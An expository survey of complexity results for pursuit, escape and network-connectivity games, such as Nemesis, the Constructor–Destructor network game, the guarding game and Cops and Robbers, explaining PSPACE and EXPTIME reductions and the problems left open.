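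The fugitive never needs to visit a vertex twice. Extra edges can't hurt him, since he can ignore them. Suppose he follows a strategy that wins as quickly as possible, and it takes him back to a vertex $v$. On this second visit, fewer edges remain and he needs fewer moves to win. But he could have played the same way from $v$ on his first visit, when those edges were also available. He would then have won faster, which contradicts the choice of strategy.

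Unlike the loop argument for the network game, this one has no gap, because there is only one token to track and deleted edges never return. So if the fugitive can win, he can win in fewer than $|V|$ moves, and depth-first search puts the problem in PSPACE. This bound also makes more than $|V|$ parallel edges effectively unbreakable, since the Nemesis never has time to delete them all.

### Turning variables and clauses into a race

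In the hardness proof for Nemesis, the fugitive must walk from a starting vertex to a distant main exit while the Nemesis tries to close it. She must use one deletion for every clause that he makes true. He arrives in time only if he makes all the clauses true.

Suppose the formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. Each variable becomes a cycle with a true side and a false side, both of length $2K$, where $K$ is larger than the number of clauses that contain any one variable. The cycles form a chain of unbreakable edges, so the fugitive has to pass each cycle on one side or the other. His walk takes $2nK$ moves whichever sides he chooses. At its end, a bundle of

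$$2nK - m + 1$$

parallel edges leads to the main exit.

Each clause has a vertex joined to its own exit by $L+1$ parallel edges, where $L$ is larger than $2nK$. Unbreakable paths of length $L$ connect this vertex to the cycles of the clause's variables. Each path starts halfway along one side of the variable's cycle, the true side for a literal $x$ and the false side for $\neg x$.

The clause exits are threats that the Nemesis can't ignore. Suppose the fugitive leaves a cycle for a clause vertex while the bundle there still has all $L+1$ edges. She can delete only $L$ of them during the $L$ moves he takes to get there, so he escapes through the last one. If she has already deleted one edge, she can delete the other $L$ while he is on his way. She must therefore delete one edge from the bundle of each clause whose path he passes. One deletion per clause is enough, even if he later passes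 another path to the same clause. She has time for these deletions because he takes $K$ moves to get halfway along a side, and fewer than $K$ clauses are connected there.

For the formula about $x$ and $y$, we can choose $K=3$ and $L=20$. If we ignore the quantifiers for now, the fugitive makes 12 moves, the main exit has 11 parallel edges, and each clause exit has 21. By the time the fugitive has arrived and the Nemesis has replied, she has made 12 deletions.

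| Values chosen by the fugitive | True clauses | Deletions left for the main exit | Edges left to the main exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ true, $y$ true | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| $x$ true, $y$ false | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| $x$ false, $y$ true | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| $x$ false, $y$ false | 1 | 11 | 0 |

He escapes exactly when his choices make both clauses true. He can't use a clause vertex as a shortcut between cycles, because the paths to it and back take 40 moves and the Nemesis closes the main exit long before then.

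### Giving the Nemesis a choice

So far the fugitive chooses every value, which proves only NP-hardness. For a $\forall$ variable, the Nemesis must be able to choose which side of the cycle he takes. She could do this by cutting the other side, but if both sides were breakable, she could cut both and trap him. Bergé and colleagues solve this problem by adding what they call the electric gadget to the cycle.

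The second edge on each side becomes a fuse, a single edge that she can delete in one turn. An unbreakable detour of two edges also leads from just before each fuse to just after the fuse on the other side. A fugitive who takes a detour changes sides and needs one more move than it takes to cross the fuse.

Suppose the Nemesis wants the variable to be true:

- If the fugitive enters on the true side, she leaves the fuse alone. He can cross it and continue on that side. If he takes the detour to the false side instead, the extra move gives her one more deletion, which is enough to close the main exit.
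- If he enters on the false side, she deletes the fuse in front of him. He has to take the detour to the true side. This costs him a move, but she has spent a deletion on the fuse, so neither has gained time.

If she wants the variable to be false, she does the same with the sides swapped. She shouldn't delete a fuse before the fugitive enters the cycle, because that uses up a deletion and gives him time for a detour. He can then reach whichever side he wants by entering on the opposite side and crossing over.

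In the game for $\exists x\,\forall y$, if the fugitive makes $x$ true, the Nemesis then makes $y$ true as well. If he enters the cycle for $y$ on the false side, his walk takes 13 moves. She uses one of her 13 deletions on the fuse, one on the only true clause and 11 to close the main exit. In the game for $\forall y\,\exists x$, he passes the cycle for $y$ first and can then choose the opposite value for $x$. She then needs two deletions at the clause exits, so one edge to the main exit remains.

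With a fuse gadget for every $\forall$ variable, the fugitive can escape exactly when the quantified formula is true. The two detours cross, so the proof doesn't cover planar graphs.

### Replacing the parallel edges

The proof for simple graphs has to imitate the parallel edges. Bergé and colleagues replace each vertex except the exits with $N$ copies, where $N$ is larger than the number of rounds in the game. The edges then change as follows:

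- An unbreakable edge between $u$ and $v$ becomes a set of edges from every copy of $u$ to every copy of $v$. The Nemesis can't block all $N$ ways to continue from the fugitive's current vertex in time.
- A fuse becomes $N$ separate edges, each joining one copy of $u$ to the matching copy of $v$. When the fugitive stands at a copy of $u$, she can cut the one edge in front of him, and he has no time to go back and try another copy.
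- A bundle of $k$ edges to an exit becomes $k$ new vertices, each adjacent to two exits. After $k$ deletions, every new vertex has only one exit edge left, and she can delete that edge when he arrives. After fewer deletions, at least one new vertex still has both exit edges, and he escapes there.

All the numbers involved and the size of the new graph are polynomial in the length of the formula. Nemesis is therefore PSPACE-complete even if every edge is single and the Nemesis can delete any of them in one turn.

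### The unlabelled network game

The unlabelled version of the network game has equally simple rules, since Constructor can only move strength or skip. She has no labels to store tape symbols or variable values, so the network can record earlier choices only by which nodes are strong, weak or deleted.

Grüner and colleagues state in Theorem 3.7 of their paper that the safety problem is PSPACE-hard even for these games. They don't repeat the proof, which they credit to the 2008 paper in which Radmacher and Thomas introduced the network game. The gadgets of Nemesis wouldn't work in the network game without major changes, because the player who deletes nodes is now the attacker and Constructor can undo his deletions. The race in Nemesis relies on every deletion being permanent.

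Every unlabelled game is a non-expanding game, and non-expanding games have no weak creation rules. The hardness result therefore applies to labelled games on a fixed set of nodes and to games in which Constructor can create strong nodes. The depth-first search for games without weak creation works for all of these versions, so their safety problems are PSPACE-complete if the bound on deletions holds. Without that bound, we would still know that the problems are in EXPTIME and that they are PSPACE-hard, since the hardness proof doesn't use the bound.

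## Which changes to the network game's rules make it easier or harder?

The safety problem is undecidable when Constructor has every type of rule, and it becomes decidable if she loses either weak creation or movement. The reachability game, in which she starts from a disconnected network and tries to connect it, stays undecidable under both of these restrictions. Grüner and colleagues gave these results in 2011:

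| Constructor's rules | Keeping the network connected (safety) | Connecting the network (reachability) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All except weak creation | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| All except movement | In EXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Only weak creation and movement | Open | Undecidable |
| No creation (non-expanding) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
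| Only movement, without labels | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

The three PSPACE-complete entries rely on the loop argument, whose published proof has a gap.

### What Constructor needs for an unlimited computation

In the undecidability proof for safety games, Constructor needs an endless supply of weak nodes to replace those that Destructor deletes, and weak creation provides it. Movement gives her a way back to deleted cells, which she needs because their labels store the contents of the tape.

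Without weak creation, she has no such supply, and the network stays polynomial in size.

Removing the remaining creation rules, or the labels as well, doesn't lower the complexity class further, because even the unlabelled game is PSPACE-hard.

If Constructor also loses movement and can only relabel, the safety problem can be solved in polynomial time. She can no longer change which nodes are active, so Destructor can delete the weak nodes in any order he likes. He wins exactly when some pair of active nodes has no path between them that runs only through strong nodes, because he can then delete every other weak node. An algorithm therefore only has to check each pair of active nodes for such a path.

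### Without movement, deleted nodes no longer matter

Theorem 3.6 of the 2011 paper covers games in which Constructor can create and relabel nodes but can't move strength. The number of nodes may still grow forever, so it isn't obvious that the game is decidable. But only moving strength can restore a deleted node, so in these games deleted nodes stay deleted. No rule depends on their labels either, so we can remove these nodes from the description of the network.

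The two offices with a weak creation rule are an example. Destructor deletes relay x, Constructor creates relay z, Destructor deletes y, and so on. After a million rounds, the full network contains a million deleted relays. If we ignore them, as well as the names of the active ones, the network is the same as at the start. Under strict play, only four positions remain:

- Two relays work and Destructor moves.
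- One relay works and Constructor moves.
- One relay works and Destructor moves.
- No relay works and Constructor moves.

Constructor wins because she can always get from the second position back to the first.

The general proof also assumes that Destructor plays a strict strategy. The printed sketch has "Constructor" here, but strict strategies are defined only for Destructor. In each round Destructor deletes one node and Constructor creates at most one, so the number of active nodes at Destructor's turns never exceeds its initial value $a$. If Destructor has no weak node left to delete and the network is connected, Constructor has won.

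There are at most

$$(2|\Sigma|+1)^a \cdot 2^{a(a-1)/2}$$

networks of this size. The first factor counts the ways to make each of $a$ places strong, weak or empty and to label the nodes. The second counts the possible sets of edges, which matter because Constructor can attach new nodes in different ways. This number is exponential in a polynomial of $a$, so the attractor algorithm finds the winner in exponential time.

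The same shortcut fails when Constructor can move strength, because a deleted node may then be a tape cell that she will need again.

Games without movement are PSPACE-hard, although the 2011 paper gives no lower bound for them. They are hard because weak creation rules are enough to simulate a machine with a fixed number of tape cells. For the same reason, attacks can be exponentially long, so a depth-first search limited to polynomially many moves can't solve these games.

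### Without relabelling, Constructor can't react to a deletion

Grüner and colleagues left open whether the safety problem is decidable when Constructor has every type of rule except relabelling. She can still change labels, because a creation rule may give new labels to the strong nodes it uses. But she can no longer distinguish an active weak node from a deleted one, because only relabelling rules require a weak node to be active. Creation rules depend only on strong nodes, and strength can move to either a weak node or a deleted one.

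The undecidability proof depends on this ability. Only the relabelling rule for three active cells in a row forces Destructor to delete the cell that becomes weak when Constructor moves strength along the tape.

Without relabelling, he can ignore the weak cell and delete a $+$ node instead. She never recovers this loss, because every later creation only makes up for the deletion in the same round. Shifting the pair of strong cells takes two movements, so she can lose two $+$ nodes per shift. If she started with 100 $+$ nodes, she would run out within 50 shifts, even if the machine ran forever.

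This shows only that the known construction fails. Some other construction might still simulate a machine, or there might be an algorithm for these games.

### Several moves in one turn

In the standard game, Constructor can restore at most one node after each deletion. Grüner and colleagues consider rules that combine several movements and relabellings in one turn. With such rules, the safety problem for non-expanding games is EXPTIME-complete.

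On a cycle of five nodes with one strong node, allowing a second movement per turn changes who wins. With one movement, Destructor wins by deleting a node that isn't adjacent to the strong one. With two, Constructor can move the strength to an active neighbour and then to the deleted node, which restores the cycle. No node is more than two steps from the strong one, so she can answer every deletion this way. On a cycle of six, two movements aren't enough, because Destructor can delete the node opposite the strong one, which is three steps away. This leaves a row of five with three cut nodes and one strong node, so he wins with his next deletion.

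Several movements also break the proof that attacks are short. Suppose there are $w$ weak nodes when Destructor is about to move. He deletes one, and Constructor then moves two strengths to two deleted nodes. Each movement leaves a weak node behind, so there are now

$$w-1+2=w+1$$

weak nodes. The level has risen, so it no longer measures Destructor's progress. The set of nodes is still fixed, though, so the attractor algorithm solves the game in exponential time.

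For the lower bound, Grüner and colleagues mention a reduction from alternating machines with polynomial memory, which can solve every problem in EXPTIME. The reduction has to let both players make choices in a computation that may run for exponentially many steps.

The cells and the nodes $\top$ and $\bot$ are strong, and are labelled and connected as in the simulation with a tape of fixed length. Two weak nodes, $c_0$ and $c_1$, replace the $+$ nodes and have edges to $\top$, $\bot$ and all the cells. The weak nodes are the only neighbours of $\top$, so Destructor wins if he deletes both.

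Suppose the machine has two possible steps, 0 and 1, and the player who wants acceptance chooses between them. Destructor makes this choice by deleting a weak node. The rule for step 0 includes a relabelling of the head's cell together with $c_0$, so it works only if $c_0$ is active. So if he deletes $c_1$, Constructor has to simulate step 0. In the same turn, she moves the strength of $\bot$ to $c_1$ and back. This restores $c_1$ as a weak node and leaves $\bot$ strong, so the network is ready for the next choice.

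When the opponent of acceptance chooses, Constructor has rules for both steps, whichever weak node Destructor has deleted. Skipping doesn't help her, because Destructor would then delete the other weak node and isolate $\top$. If the machine accepts, no rule applies and he wins in the same way. If he can't force it to accept, she can continue forever.

This construction would fail if each turn allowed only one move. Constructor would need separate turns to record Destructor's choice and to restore the node he deleted, and Destructor could delete the other node between those turns.

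*On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) also uses alternating machines to prove that a game is EXPTIME-complete. In this game, a saboteur disables nodes, which a traveller must then avoid, and the two players' moves represent the machine's existential and universal choices.

### Connecting a network can be a computation for one player

In the reachability game, Constructor tries to connect the network, using the same powers she has in the safety game, where she tries to keep it connected. Destructor can still only delete nodes, which may even help Constructor by removing a node she would otherwise have to connect. A true reversal of the safety game would instead have Destructor try to connect the network and Constructor try to prevent it.

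This difference lets Constructor simulate a machine without pressure from Destructor. She needs the machine to run forever in the safety game, but in the reachability game she wants it to halt, after which a rule lets her connect the network.

Strong creation and relabelling are enough for this. The initial network can consist of a strong cell and a strong node $\top$, with no edge between them. The cells of the tape form a row, and their labels repeat the numbers 1, 2, 3. Suppose the machine, in state $q$ and reading $a$, writes $b$, moves right and enters state $p$. Constructor then has the rule

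$$\langle (i,a,q),\ (j,c) \rightarrow (i,b),\ (j,c,p) \rangle$$

for every symbol $c$, where $j$ is the number after $i$, and 1 follows 3. For a step to the left, $j$ is the number before $i$.

A relabelling rule, unlike a creation rule, works only on adjacent nodes, so repeating numbers are enough to tell left from right. When the head is at the last cell and needs more tape, a strong creation rule adds a blank cell next to it. When the machine halts, another creation rule connects the network by adding a node with edges to the head's cell and to $\top$.

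Every node is strong, so Destructor can only skip. Constructor wins exactly when the machine halts, so the reachability problem is undecidable even if Destructor never makes a move.

With the same two types of rule, the safety game is easy to decide. The game ends once Destructor runs out of weak nodes, and it doesn't matter what the machine might do afterwards.

Grüner and colleagues state that weak creation and movement are also enough to make reachability undecidable, even if Destructor never moves. As in their safety proof, only two neighbouring cells are strong at a time. Constructor no longer has to replace a node on every turn, so she doesn't need the relabelling rule that threatened Destructor in the safety game. This is why the table has an answer for reachability but not for safety when Constructor has only weak creation and movement.

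Radmacher and Thomas proved the first result of this kind in 2008. They showed that a version of the game is undecidable if Constructor has to reach a biconnected network, one that stays connected if any single node is removed. The 2011 paper adapts the result to ordinary connectivity.

In the reachability game, a finite search can confirm every win for Constructor, rather than every win for Destructor. If Destructor can keep the network disconnected forever, there may be no general way to confirm that.

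The 2011 paper leaves open whether reachability is decidable when Constructor has only creation rules. She could still change the labels of strong nodes, but she could choose nodes anywhere in the network. The simulation above wouldn't work, because nothing would force the head to move to a neighbouring cell.

### Reachability on a fixed set of nodes

Without creation rules, the attractor algorithm shows that the reachability problem is in EXPTIME, as it does for the safety problem. Grüner and colleagues also state that the reachability problem is PSPACE-hard, by a reduction from the sabotage game.

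To build such a reduction, we can replace each vertex of the sabotage graph with a strong node and each edge with a weak node between its two ends. A label marks Traveller's position. In one turn, Constructor moves this label through an active edge node to the next vertex, using two relabellings. Destructor deletes edge nodes, and Constructor can't restore them.

We also need a strong hub, which the label can't enter, with edges to all the vertex nodes so that his deletions don't separate them. Another strong node, $z$, starts isolated, and a deleted node $x$ has edges to the goal and to $z$. If the label reaches the goal, a movement rule lets Constructor move the goal's strength to $x$, which connects $z$ to the rest. She can therefore connect the network exactly when Traveller can reach the goal.

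Another proof of PSPACE-hardness doesn't need Destructor. A machine with polynomial memory uses only a fixed number of tape cells, so we can make them all strong and simulate the machine with relabelling rules. When the machine accepts, a movement rule restores a node that connects the cells to an isolated strong node.

In the sabotage reduction, both players make choices, but the game is short because every deletion is permanent. The machine simulation can run for exponentially many turns, but only Constructor makes choices. A proof of EXPTIME-hardness would need a game that can run that long and in which both players make choices, as in the version with several moves per turn. As of 2011, the exact complexity for one move per turn was open.

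### Vertex cover as an unlabelled game

In the unlabelled reachability game, Constructor can only move strength. Grüner and colleagues prove that this game is NP-hard by reducing vertex cover to it. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of $k$ vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

For a triangle with vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$ and $k=2$, the network has three deleted nodes for the vertices, three weak nodes $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$ for the edges, and two strong nodes $s_1$ and $s_2$. Each weak node is joined to the two ends of its edge, and each strong node is joined to $a$, $b$ and $c$. No two active nodes are adjacent, so the network starts in five pieces.

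If Destructor skips, the game goes as follows:

| Constructor's move | Nodes connected to $a$ | Nodes still separate |
|---|---|---|
| Moves strength from $s_1$ to $a$ | $s_1$, $s_2$, $ab$, $ca$ | $bc$ |
| Moves strength from $s_2$ to $b$ | $b$, $s_1$, $s_2$, $ab$, $bc$, $ca$ | None |

She wins because $a$ and $b$ form a vertex cover. Deleting a node wouldn't help Destructor. If he deletes $bc$ after her first move, the remaining nodes are already connected. If he deletes $ab$, $ca$ or $s_1$, her second move still connects everything, since $s_2$ is adjacent to both $a$ and $b$.

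With one strong node $s$, Constructor should lose, because no single vertex touches all three edges. But if Destructor always skipped, Constructor could move the strength from $s$ to $a$, back to $s$, and then to $b$. This would make both $a$ and $b$ active and the network connected.

Destructor prevents this by deleting a vertex node as soon as strength leaves it, and skipping otherwise. If she moves the strength from $a$ back to $s$, he deletes $a$, and the network is the same as at the start. If she moves it from $a$ to an edge node instead, he also deletes $a$.

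Under this strategy, there are never more active vertex nodes than Constructor has strengths. No two vertex nodes are adjacent, so she can't move strength directly from one to another. Before she can restore another vertex node, she has to move strength off an old one, which gives her opponent time to delete the old node. He never deletes an edge node, but an edge node is connected to other nodes only if at least one of its ends is active. Constructor can therefore win only if the graph has a vertex cover with no more vertices than she has strengths.

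For a graph with $v$ vertices and $e$ edges, the network has $v+e+k$ nodes, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

### How many moves Constructor needs without labels

The PSPACE upper bound for unlabelled reachability comes from another limit on loops. Let $|V|$ be the number of all nodes and $|S|$ the number of strong nodes. Grüner and colleagues state that if Constructor can win, she can do so with at most

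$$2|S||V|^2-1$$

moves.

She never needs to skip, so we can assume she shifts a strength on every turn. If one strength makes $2|V|^2$ shifts, it must go through at least $2|V|$ loops that begin and end at the same node $v$. According to the proof, such a loop can be useful only if it restores a node or forces Destructor to delete one to avoid losing.

If she later makes another loop from $v$ to restore the same node, the proof leaves out the earlier loop. This leaves at most $|V|$ loops for restoration. In the same way, it leaves at most $|V|-1$ loops that force a deletion, one for each node other than $v$. The total is at most $2|V|-1$ loops, so each strength needs fewer than $2|V|^2$ shifts. Adding these up over all strengths gives the bound above.

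The triangle example has eight nodes, two of them strong, so the bound is 255 moves, although two are enough. For a network of 100 nodes with 10 strong ones, it is 199,999. The bound is polynomial in the size of the network, so a depth-first search that stops after that many of Constructor's moves needs only polynomial memory.

The proof has the same weakness as the loop argument for safety games. It considers one strength at a time, but the first of two similar loops may have forced Destructor to make a deletion that helped another strength, so leaving out that loop could change the rest of the play. If the bound failed, the problem would still be in EXPTIME and, by the vertex-cover reduction, NP-hard.

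Grüner and colleagues conjecture that non-expanding reachability games are easier without labels than with them. The results in the table don't imply this, even if the bound holds, because as of 2011 nobody had ruled out that both versions are PSPACE-complete.

### Repairing the network again and again

The 2011 paper suggests two aims for Constructor that lie between keeping the network connected and connecting it once. Under a recurrence condition, she has to make it connected infinitely often. Under a persistence condition, she has to keep it connected from some point onwards, but it may become disconnected before then.

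On a cycle of five nodes with one strong node, Constructor loses the safety game but wins the recurrence game. The nodes are numbered 1 to 5 around the cycle, and node 1 is strong. Destructor deletes 3, which leaves the row 4–5–1–2, and Constructor skips her turn. He then disconnects the network by deleting 5, but she restores 5 by moving the strength there from 1, which reconnects the network. He deletes 1, which is now weak, and she restores it by moving the strength back. This can go on forever, with the network connected after each of her turns. His other deletions don't help him, because she can always restore a neighbour of the strong node or protect the middle of a row of three.

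Constructor loses the persistence game on the same cycle. After deleting node 3, Destructor waits whenever the network is disconnected. Each time she reconnects it, the four active nodes form a row, and the two in the middle are cut nodes. She has only one strong node, so at least one of these cut nodes is weak, and he can delete it to disconnect the network again.

If the set of nodes is fixed, both games are in EXPTIME, because an algorithm can list all the positions and then solve either game in time polynomial in their number. Grüner and colleagues also mention conditions written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as the condition that the network must always become connected again after a disconnection. For games with conditions in this logic and no creation rules, they report an EXPTIME lower bound and a doubly exponential upper bound,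 $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ time for some polynomial $p$. Both bounds come from Grüner's 2011 diploma thesis.

A network operator may care more about how many strong nodes she needs than about whether a particular number is enough. According to the 2011 paper, simple heuristics find small but not always optimal numbers for various classes of networks, along with efficient winning strategies.

### Later work on the open cases

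These cases were open in 2011, and later work may have settled some of them. According to RWTH Aachen's publication list, the 2013 journal version by Grüner and colleagues extends the 2008 and 2011 papers. Raju and colleagues cite the 2008 and 2013 papers but don't address the open cases. They mention the network game only to distinguish it from their own, in which the saboteur alone changes the network and the traveller may not see all the damage.

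The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists five works related to the paper by Radmacher and Thomas. One is the journal article on connectivity games. The others are about sabotage games, the logic of sabotage and reachability games on trees.

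## Which restrictions change the complexity of other games of pursuit, escape and defence?

Changing one rule of a pursuit game can turn a PSPACE-complete problem into one solvable in linear time, or make it EXPTIME-complete. The rule may limit where a player can act, how long play can last, or what a player can see or control.

### Deleting edges only at the fugitive's vertex

In Nemesis, the defender, called the Nemesis, permanently deletes one edge after each of the fugitive's moves to keep him from reaching an exit. The game is PSPACE-complete if she can delete edges anywhere. Bergé and colleagues also study a variant called Blizzard, in which she can delete only edges at the fugitive's current vertex, and an algorithm can find the winner in linear time.

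The algorithm resembles the attractor computation. It starts with the exits and repeatedly adds every vertex that has at least two neighbours in the set. When the fugitive arrives at such a vertex, the Nemesis can delete only one of the edges to vertices that joined earlier, so he takes another. Her earlier deletions removed only edges at vertices he has left, and he no longer needs those edges. A vertex outside the set has at most one edge into the set, and she deletes that edge when he arrives. He therefore wins exactly when he starts at an exit or next to a vertex in the set.

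Suppose he starts at $s$, whose only neighbour is $r$. Two more edges lead from $r$ to $a$ and $b$. Each of these has an edge to an exit of its own and an edge to $c$, and $c$ has edges to two further exits. In Blizzard, $c$ joins the set, then $a$ and $b$, and then $r$, so the fugitive wins. In Nemesis he loses:

| The fugitive moves to | The Nemesis deletes |
|---|---|
| $r$ | One of the two exit edges at $c$ |
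| $a$ | The exit edge at $a$ |
| $c$ | The other exit edge at $c$ |
| $b$ | The exit edge at $b$ |

If he goes to $b$ before $a$, she does the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Her first deletion decides the game, but Blizzard's rules forbid it because he hasn't reached $c$ yet.

### Escape trees

The fugitive loses this game of Nemesis because his routes through $a$ and $b$ both rely on $c$. He would win if the two routes were separate. An escape tree is a tree within the graph in which every non-leaf vertex has exactly two children and every leaf is an exit. When the fugitive reaches its root, the Nemesis can damage only one half of the tree with her next deletion. He moves into the other half, which is a smaller escape tree, and continues until he reaches an exit. So he wins if his starting vertex or one of its neighbours is the root of an escape tree.

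If the graph is a tree, or if no vertex has more than three edges, this is the only way the fugitive can win. The proof first removes dead ends. If a vertex has only two edges, the fugitive uses one to enter and the Nemesis deletes the other, so he never gains by going there.

Suppose the graph is a tree and the fugitive's winning strategy begins with a move to $v$. If only one branch beyond $v$ began with an escape tree, the Nemesis would cut it off immediately. So at least two branches must begin with escape trees. Because the graph is a tree, these escape trees share no vertices, so together they make $v$ the root of an escape tree.

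If the two branches meet, they form a cycle. In a graph with at most three edges per vertex, each vertex on the cycle has at most one edge that leaves the cycle. The Nemesis deletes that edge whenever the fugitive arrives at the vertex, so the fugitive can only keep walking around the cycle.

The limit of three edges also makes escape trees easy to find. Every vertex inside the tree needs one edge to enter and two to leave, so the tree must use all three. The algorithm follows all the branches from a possible root and checks that two of them contain no cycle and don't meet. This takes linear time. With four edges at a vertex, there is a choice of which to use, and Bergé and colleagues prove that finding an escape tree is NP-complete.

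In general, the fugitive can also win without an escape tree. Bergé and colleagues give the example of a square grid in which each corner has two exits and every other border vertex has one. If he starts six steps from the nearest exit, the Nemesis has time to delete one exit edge at each of the four corners before he reaches the border. She then deletes the last exit edge wherever he arrives. If he starts five steps away, she has time for only three corners. Bergé and colleagues state, without a full proof, that he then wins by walking around the border. There is no escape tree near his starting vertex, because it would need eight separate vertices with two exits each, and the grid has only four.

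### Fewer exits and planar graphs

Limiting the number of exits makes the game easier to decide only if there is just one exit. In a simple graph with one exit, the Nemesis waits until the fugitive is next to the exit and then deletes the edge between them. The fugitive therefore wins only if he starts at the exit or next to it.

The game is PSPACE-complete even with only two exits. To reduce a game with many exits to one with two, Bergé and colleagues turn the old exits into ordinary vertices. They then add two new exits and $n+1$ other vertices, where $n$ is the number of vertices in the original graph, and connect each of these $n+1$ vertices to all the old exits and both new exits. The fugitive needs at most $n$ moves to reach an old exit, so at least one of the $n+1$ vertices is still intact when he gets there. He moves to it and escapes through one of the two new exits.

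This result also implies that Cat Herding is PSPACE-complete. In this game, which has no exits, a herder deletes edges and a cat tries to stay free for more than a given number of rounds. If the original graph has $m$ edges, the reduction attaches a group of $2m$ mutually adjacent vertices to each of the two exits. A cat that reaches one of these groups can stay free for more than $2m$ rounds. Otherwise, the herder needs at most $m$ rounds to cut the cat off from both groups and $m$ more to trap it.

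The complexity of Nemesis on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, is only partly known. Bergé and colleagues prove that the game is NP-hard on planar multigraphs by reducing a planar version of 3-SAT to it. They cannot extend the proof to quantified formulas, because the detours that give the Nemesis her choices cross each other. The complexity on planar multigraphs therefore lies somewhere between NP-hard and PSPACE-complete. For planar graphs without parallel edges, they don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

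### Guarding a region

In the guarding game, several cops have to keep a robber out of a region forever. The robber first chooses a vertex outside the region, and the cops then choose theirs inside it. The two sides take turns, and on the cops' turn each of them may move to a neighbouring vertex or stay put. The robber wins if he enters the region at a vertex without a cop. Šámal and Valla (2011), in *The guarding game is E-complete*, collect the known results, which depend on the part of the graph where the robber can walk:

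| The robber's part of the graph | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Path or cycle | Polynomial time |
| Tree | NP-complete |
| Directed graph without cycles | PSPACE-complete |
| Any undirected graph | PSPACE-hard |
| Any directed graph | E-complete |

On a tree, a winning strategy for the cops can be written as a short list, with one placement of the cops for each vertex where the robber might be. When he moves away from his starting vertex, they move to the next placement, and when he turns back, they undo their last move. One placement per vertex is enough because a tree has only one direct route from his starting vertex to any other. A nondeterministic machine can guess this list and check it in polynomial time.

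Finding the placements is NP-complete even if the robber can use only four vertices, one in the middle and three around it.

If the robber's part is a directed graph without cycles, he can never return to a vertex he has left. He gains nothing by waiting, since the cops can wait too, so he makes at most as many moves as his part has vertices. A depth-first search of the game therefore needs only polynomial memory. But the cops' placement may now depend on the route he has taken, and a complete list of their replies can be exponentially long.

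If the robber can walk around a directed cycle, play can last exponentially long. The class E contains the problems solvable in time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the input length. EXPTIME also allows longer running times, such as $2^{n^2}$. But any problem in EXPTIME reduces to one in E, because we can pad the input with meaningless symbols until the running time is at most $2^{cn}$ for the new length. An E-complete problem is therefore EXPTIME-complete.

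To show that the guarding game is in E, Šámal and Valla count its positions without distinguishing between the cops. If 100 cops guard a region with 100 vertices, there are $10^{200}$ placements when the cops are distinguished, but only about $4.5 \times 10^{58}$ when they are interchangeable. In general, there are at most $2^{cn}$ positions, so the attractor algorithm takes time of the same form.

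The hardness proof uses a version of Stockmeyer and Chandra's formula game in which each player tries to make their own formula true. Each variable has a cop on a small cycle, where two vertices represent true and false. The robber walks around a cycle of five vertices. On each lap, he can change one of his variables and then enter the region if his formula is true. The cops can then change one of theirs and, if their formula is true, close the entrance forever.

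Removing one edge from the robber's part of this graph leaves no directed cycles there. The robber can then go around at most once, so the game is in PSPACE. With that edge, the guarding game is in PSPACE only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

Šámal and Valla also derive a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. For some constant $c>1$, every deterministic Turing machine with one tape that solves the game needs more than

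$$c^{\,n/(\log n)^2}$$

steps for infinitely many input lengths $n$.

### Cops and Robbers

In Cops and Robbers, the robber is the defender and must avoid capture forever. The cops choose their starting vertices, then the robber chooses his, and everyone can see everyone else. On the cops' turn, each cop may move to a neighbouring vertex or stay put, and then the robber may do the same. The cops win if one of them reaches the robber's vertex. The problem is to decide whether $k$ cops can catch the robber on a given graph.

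If the number of cops $k$ is fixed, the attractor algorithm solves the game in polynomial time, because a graph with $n$ vertices allows at most $n^{k+1}$ placements of the cops and the robber. For a graph with 100 vertices, this bound is a million with two cops and $10^{42}$ with 20.

Kinnersley proved in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* (2013) that the problem is EXPTIME-complete if $k$ is part of the input. Goldstein and Reingold had conjectured this in 1995 and had proved it for directed graphs and for games in which the input gives the starting positions. Until 2010, nobody had shown that the ordinary game was even NP-hard. Bergé and colleagues call the problem PSPACE-complete, which would be true only if PSPACE equalled EXPTIME.

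The proof is harder because all the cops can move at once, so Kinnersley starts with a game in which only one cop may move per turn. To enforce this rule in the ordinary game, he labels each of the cops' vertices with a number from 1 to $k$ and adds a refuge of $k$ vertices for the robber. The cops can guard the whole refuge only if they occupy one vertex of each number. A cop halfway through a move always stands on a vertex labelled 1, so only one cop can be halfway at a time. If the cops break this formation, the robber flees to the refuge and stays safe until they restore it.

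Kinnersley also reports that Fomin, Golovach and Prałat proved the problem PSPACE-complete under various limits on how long the game may last. With a polynomial limit on the number of rounds, depth-first search can solve it in polynomial memory.

### Sabotage with a limited budget

Raju and colleagues restrict both players in their sabotage game for network security. A traveller tries to reach one of several goals, and a saboteur has to keep the traveller away from them by deleting nodes. Each player moves along their own set of edges. The complexity depends on how many nodes the saboteur can delete and which deletions the traveller can see:

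| The saboteur can delete | The traveller can see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of nodes (B1) | All deletions (T1), none (T2) or only adjacent ones (T3) | PSPACE-complete |
| At most a constant number $m$ (B2) | All deletions (T1) | Polynomial time |
| At most a constant number $m$ (B2) | No deletions (T2) | PSPACE-complete |
| At most a constant number $m$ (B2) | Only deletions at adjacent nodes (T3) | EXPTIME-complete |

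They also define a restriction B3, under which the saboteur cannot move directly from every node to every other, but their table has no separate row for it.

If the number of deletions is unlimited, the game ends within polynomially many rounds, so it is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-hard by reduction from the classical sabotage game. If the saboteur can delete at most a fixed number $m$ of nodes and the traveller sees all the deletions, there are only polynomially many positions. For example, with 100 nodes and $m=3$, there are 166,751 possible sets of deleted nodes.

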